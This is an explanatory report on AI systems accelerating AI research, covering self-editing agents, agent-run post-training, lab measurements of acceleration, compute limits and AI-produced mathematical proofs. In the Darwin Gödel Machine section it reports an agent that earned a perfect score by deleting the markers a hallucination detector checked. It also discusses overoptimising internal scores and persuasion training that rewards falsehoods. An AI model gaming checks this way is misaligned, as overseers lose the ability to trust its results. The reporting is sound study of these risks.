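- A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made that step 23% faster in the training of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve itself uses. It cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
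- A simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of a forthcoming AI chip.

The drop from 23% to 1% is an instance of Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If making a step 23% faster cuts the total time by 1%, that step must have taken up about 5% of the total, so making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

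AlphaEvolve thus helped make its successor's training cheaper, but the feedback was weak because a 1% saving barely affects how well the next model finds further savings. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the cycle took months.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also search for improvements to its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and some simple tools, and builds an archive of variants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. A model reads the record of that agent's failures and suggests a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new version joins the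 archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. The best result was 39% when the starting agent made all the edits, and 23% when each round built on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive of earlier ones. The archive therefore mattered more than getting better at self-editing, which seems to have added about 11 points. That estimate is uncertain because search runs vary and, with 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

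The changes included more precise file editing, retries and a way to choose between several solutions. They also helped when the researchers used a different language model. But human developers use similar tools, and by the end of 2025 newer models scored above 70% on the full benchmark with very simple software around them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the system uses benchmark scores to decide which agents to keep, and that parts of the search process never change. Agents could also exploit the fixed score. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for.

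### Post-training a model without people

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, and it usually occupies a research team for weeks. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had agents do it for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, as an entry in a public competition on logic puzzles. People wrote and checked the initial training code, then left the system to run four rounds:

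1. Eight identical agents each get a fresh copy of the initial code. One runs it as a baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven each try a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data.
2. The agents edit the code and data, launch the training, fix failures and score the resulting models.
3. Another agent summarises the eight reports and compares them with the competition's leaderboard.
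4. A further agent rewrites the search instructions for the next round. It cannot change the initial code or its own standing rules.

In an earlier version, specialised agents for data, training and evaluation built on each other's unfinished work. Shi and colleagues abandoned it because unintended differences accumulated until they could no longer tell which change had caused a result.

The scores show a growing difference between the system's internal test and the leaderboard:

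| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents focused on equation puzzles, the weakest category. They raised its internal score from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave the category less weight, its internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The instructions for round four therefore no longer included a goal of raising internal scores, and favored changes likely to carry over to the leaderboard. The final score of 0.86 ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

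The system deserves only part of the credit that Shi and colleagues give it for discovering this reversal. Under the standing rules, the agent already had to rank the leaderboard above the internal score and watch the difference between them, so the agents diagnosed a case of overoptimisation that people had told them to look for. They also needed the leaderboard score to do so, since an internal score of 0.93 would otherwise have looked like a breakthrough.

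The search used the leaderboard after each round, so the score of 0.86 does not come from a fully independent test. The last gain was a single point, and nobody has repeated the campaign. Even so, a near-tie with the best human entry is strong evidence that agents can run this kind of work when the score is clear. The same system has since post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there is no human result to compare them with.

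### What the laboratories measure

The largest research efforts are inside companies, several of which published measurements in 2026. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models are improving, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

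*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

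Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace.

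OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them, and also tracks agent use, code and experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

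These rates depend on what researchers choose to delegate. They understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit agents. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that a model judges whether each task succeeded and that the figures exclude uncertain cases.

Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, up from under 1% in February. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For AI to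 account for most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

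The two statements may refer to different periods, or to different things, since AI could contribute a lot to a gain without raising the long-run rate of progress. Google's index and METR's estimate are about the pace of progress, while the figures on delegated tasks and AI-written code are about how researchers work. A company can automate much of its coding and still progress at its old pace if something other than coding limits it.

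### Compute for experiments

The most obvious constraint on automated research is the computing power needed to test ideas. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model, limits each experiment to five minutes. Shi and colleagues estimate that a run with a 30-billion-parameter model costs roughly a thousand times as much and takes weeks.

Random variation between runs makes small improvements slow to confirm. Suppose two training recipes differ by half a point, and each recipe's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Each recipe then needs 32 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. On one machine, 64 five-minute runs take just over five hours, but 64 two-week runs would keep one cluster busy for about two and a half years. Testing more candidates also makes the top score more likely to be inflated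 by luck. If eight equally good recipes were each run once, the best would score 1.4 points above average, on average.

Agents can supply more research labour, but whether that helps depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights, research output is

Y = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is labour, K is compute, both measured relative to their present level, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. A high σ means that one can easily stand in for the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(L · K). If compute stays fixed at K = 1, extra labour multiplies output as follows:

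| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could at most double output. At an elasticity of 2, a hundred times the labour yields about 30 times the output. The two cases give similar results when labour only doubles, so small speed-ups are weak evidence of what far more labour would do.

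Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative cost of each changed. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute equally, but about zero when they measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest current models it could run. In the formula, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 35 under the first estimate and does not increase it at all under the second.

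The disagreement is over whether small experiments are informative about large models. If they are, clever researchers can get by with small experiments. Otherwise, every important idea needs a large run, and adding researchers would only leave more ideas waiting to be tested. The estimates are rough because they use data from only four companies, and most of the data predate capable research agents.

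The same issue affects the interpretation of METR's figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. On this basis, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. METR is confident, as Lorica notes, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute used to try out ideas.

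OpenAI also says compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. By August, the median researcher there was using over $600 of agent time a day at list prices. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Spare capacity was also in high demand. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the processors allocated to that model class fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

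### Choosing questions and judging results

Program search needs somebody to choose the problem and define how programs are scored. Chen and colleagues divide the remaining human role into checking whether an answer is good and deciding what is worth evaluating. A better verifier helps only with the first task. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the text its agents produce. Share of text is a crude measure, though, because an important decision may take one sentence.

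Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They used the central questions from two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training set. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with a $3,000 budget for model use, plus processors for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results.

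The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Both of their papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the human authors' early ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

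The agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible generation-verification gap here, because a model that can recognise weak research could supply a training signal for better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Calculating Youden's index would also require knowing how often the tool accepts good papers.

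The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and two questions are a small sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures, so a single model or set of tools is unlikely to be the cause. But both companies have since released stronger models, and some of these failures, such as misjudging the time available, look easier to fix than a lack of good ideas.

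*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, takes the research direction from the original paper's author and tests whether an agent can carry it out. It supplies the direction because, when an agent picks its own topic, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor work or both.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests judgement at an earlier stage. A model reads a hypothesis and an experimental plan, without the results, and decides whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The benchmark contains 1,099 proposals drawn from conference submissions, 641 labelled sound and 458 unsound, so a model that approved every plan would be right 58% of the time. Most of the labels come from reviewers who had seen the full papers, including the results. Experts also judged a subset from the proposals alone.

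Such labels are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Using many papers reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove the bias from a shared taste for fashionable topics. The value of a research direction may also take years to become clear, which makes it a slow signal for training.

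### Whether the gains compound

Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects) that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. Agents are good at improving a single metric, but building a leading model means balancing many goals, and a better test score does not always make a model more useful. Adding agents brings diminishing returns because similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for them. He also expects people to keep control of budgets, since no company is likely to let its models alone decide how to spend billions of dollars of compute.

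A reader replied that models could generate a nearly unlimited supply of useful mathematical data, which would weaken the argument from complexity. Such data might help with mathematics and code, where results are easy to check, but it doesn't address how to choose research questions or allocate compute.

METR's findings are a more serious challenge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

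The two sides disagree about how much progress it takes to double the speed of research again. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and all the doublings after the first fit into one more year. If each requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year, which is still exponential growth. If each requires three times as much, the next takes 18 months and the one after takes 27, so the acceleration fades.

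One observed doubling is consistent with all three cases, and also with a one-off gain from adopting coding agents, which is roughly what Lambert expects. A second doubling much sooner than the first would be strong evidence against Lambert's view, especially if it came without a matching increase in compute.

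## Evidence of performance beyond humans

When people say that an AI system has passed human level, they may mean any of four things:

- It does better than the people who produced its training data.
- It does better than a typical expert.
- It does better than the best expert.
- It has found a result that nobody had found before.

A system can produce new results, or outperform the people whose data it was trained on, without outperforming the best humans. Doctoral students regularly prove new theorems without being the best mathematicians in the world, and a program trained on beginners' chess games could beat all of those beginners and still lose to an average club player. New results also vary in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* introduces a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems and sorts them into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

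### How imitation can beat its sources

A model that copies people perfectly also copies their mistakes, which is why SPIN could only approach the quality of its human data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this for data from several experts. If k experts contribute equally and expert i gives output y to input x with probability f_i(y | x), an ideal model learns

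f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ_i f_i(y | x)

When a model trained to imitate a group of experts samples at a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. But at a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the output with the highest average probability, which works like a majority vote.

Suppose three chess players face the same four positions. In each of the first three, a different player always blunders and the other two always find the best move. The fourth contains a trap that each player avoids only 40% of the time. Each player then finds the best move 60% of the time on average, and so does a model that copies them at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always chooses the players' most common move. This raises its average to 75%, because it avoids the blunders that only one player makes,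 but it also falls into the trap every time because the players usually do.

The experts can also know different things. Suppose ten specialists answer four-option questions spread evenly over ten subjects, and each is always right in a different subject and guesses in the other nine. Each specialist scores 32.5% on average. On every question, the right answer has a probability of 32.5% averaged across the specialists, and each wrong answer has 22.5%, so the low-temperature model picks the right answer every time.

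To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used games from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by playing 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strength levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

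At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that sampling at low temperature acts like a majority vote among the players, which removes occasional blunders.

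The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, while players rated 1500 share too many weaknesses for voting to help. In positions that came up often, the stronger players' moves were indeed less varied. But the study used only three datasets, and the limited capacity of such a small network might also have kept all three models near the same rating.

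A rating of 1500 is amateur level, so these models outperform the people who supplied their data but remain well below experts. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this denoising from skill selection, as in the example of the ten specialists, and from skill generalisation, in which a model goes beyond what any of its sources could do. In its experiments with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, several kinds of variety in the data help models outperform their sources.

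### Problems that nobody had solved

Voting among experts can't overturn a belief that most of them share. In 2026, AI systems overturned such beliefs more than once. They also settled other famous questions that had divided opinion or that nobody knew how to approach.

| Problem | Origin | Answer in 2026 | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | False (May) | Mathematicians reading the proof |
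| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False in three or more dimensions (July) | Direct calculation, Isabelle, Lean |
| Whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Jean Leray, 1934 | They can (September) | Lean |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Volker Strassen, 1969 | 9/4 (November) | Outside researchers for the faster method, Lean for the exponent |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (November) | Several independent proof checkers |

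Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), there is a fixed ε > 0 and a series of ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that ε can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as n increases. The Decoder reports that Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and nine outside mathematicians verified it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that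 was exciting in itself.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. If such a map can be undone near every point, which is the case when a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the conjecture holds that a polynomial map can undo it everywhere. The counterexample, as given by Baez (2026), fits on a few lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³,
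3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y,
2x − x³z − 3x²y )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to try.

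The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. With the school method, doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Many researchers expected the best possible method to bring this factor close to 4, for an exponent of 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's proof puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, which makes the factor about 4.8. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and in November it published the proof that no method can have a smaller exponent.

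The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s. It says that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody could check it by reading.

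The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

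These checks leave the ideas unexplained. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable version because the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. By contrast, human experts had already worked through an October proof of a weaker statement (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

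In cryptography, too, checking a proof is different from judging what follows from it. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. If n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1,024. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), Lean checked the proofs. Experts had to judge whether the attack endangers encryption in use, and a panel of cryptographers concluded that it does not break the current US standards.

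### Attempts and failures

A proof found after 4,000 failed attempts is still valid. But the number of attempts matters for judging how capable a system is, and companies publish their successes more readily than their failures.

OpenAI's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is the most informative evidence. It announced new results from an internal model, comprising 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from roughly 4,000 problems tried, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent and took about three hours of computing on average, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that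 a computer can check, by the Xena Project's count. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

Other releases provide less information. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. But OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success. In February, OpenAI had attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors already had solutions. For some of these problems, people picked the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

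A list of open problems is also a biased sample, since it contains only problems that people have failed to solve. Suppose mathematicians and an AI system each solve half of 1,000 problems, independently. The system would still solve about 250 of the 500 that the mathematicians left open, and all of those would be new results. New results alone therefore don't show that a system is better than the best experts.

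The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a case where the problem happened to suit a machine's strengths. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people had named this result in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerous AI. A week before the proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

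### Persuasion, a skill without a formal check

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured persuasion by its effect on people, because no program can certify that an argument is convincing. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassers reasonably represent typical experts, and debate champions are close to the best, although winning a debate is a somewhat different skill from changing a listener's mind.

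The study measures an ability the systems already had, and several kinds of training could have produced it. Human text contains much persuasive writing, and a model trained on far more of it than any person has read can draw on more facts and arguments, much as the low-temperature model drew on ten specialists. Preference-based fine-tuning may also contribute, because raters probably prefer answers that convince them, so training can reward persuasion even if nobody intended it. A developer could also train a model directly on changes in opinion or on money raised.

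Raters' mistakes matter less here than in most preference training, because the listener's reaction is what the system is trained to produce. But the signal is noisy: it takes about 2,000 conversations with each of two appeals, one persuading 12% of people to give and the other 10%, for the difference to be twice its standard error. Training on this signal also rewards convincing falsehoods as much as convincing truths, so a system could become more persuasive than any person without becoming better informed.

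### Which ingredient was responsible

The companies have said little about how they trained the models behind these results. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, according to OpenAI's statement in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Its training could still have included reinforcement learning on checked answers, which is common for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training another model on August 28, and that by September 21 the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. This rapid progress doesn't establish which training signal produced the ability.

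The results clearly drew heavily on human mathematics. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that the model behind the unit distance result invented nothing fundamentally new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI systems have an edge because they can persist longer with difficult mathematics without being overwhelmed. One of the August proofs starts where an earlier paper by Henry Yuen stopped. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof goes further using techniques that specialists probably knew collectively. If so, the model reached a new result by combining techniques that no single person had put together, which is also how mathematicians often make progress.

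People helped during the work as well as before it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Alpöge describes months of joint work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, in which he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and Claude then moved far ahead of him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI published on October 6, so one company's AI helped another's. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

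Even with full records, dividing the credit among methods could be impossible. Suppose a base model solves 1 problem in 100. Long search raises this to 5, reinforcement learning on checked answers also raises it to 5, and the two together raise it to 30. Search adds 4 problems if we count it first and 25 if we count it last, so its share of the credit depends on the order. The successes of 2026 show that human text, human ratings, checked answers and search can together go beyond what people had achieved, but not what any one of these would do alone.

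The source of performance is easier to identify in a few older systems. AlphaZero used no human games, so its strength must come from self-play and search, while the Lichess models learned only by imitation. AlphaEvolve searched without changing its model's weights, but that model had already learned from human text and code.

An experiment on modern language models could isolate one method as follows:

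1. Researchers take a base model with a documented training set and make several identical copies.
2. They train one copy on further human-written proofs, one on its own proofs that a checker accepts, and one on its own proofs that it judges to be correct. All three get the same amount of computing.
3. A fourth copy gets no training and spends the same amount of computing on extra attempts at the test problems.
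4. The researchers publish a list of open problems in advance and give the copies no hints. A proof checker decides every case, and the failures appear alongside the successes.

The untrained copy shows whether training achieves anything that more sampling would not. Reliably telling a 9% success rate from 6% would take about 1,200 problems per copy if each copy had a separate set, and somewhat fewer if they all worked on the same ones. At three hours per problem, that comes to 3,600 hours of computing per copy, which a large laboratory could easily provide.

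Such an experiment would measure what each method adds to a model already trained on human mathematics. Removing the mathematics from the base model's training set would be a stricter test of self-improvement, but the resulting model might never produce a valid proof for the checker to reward.
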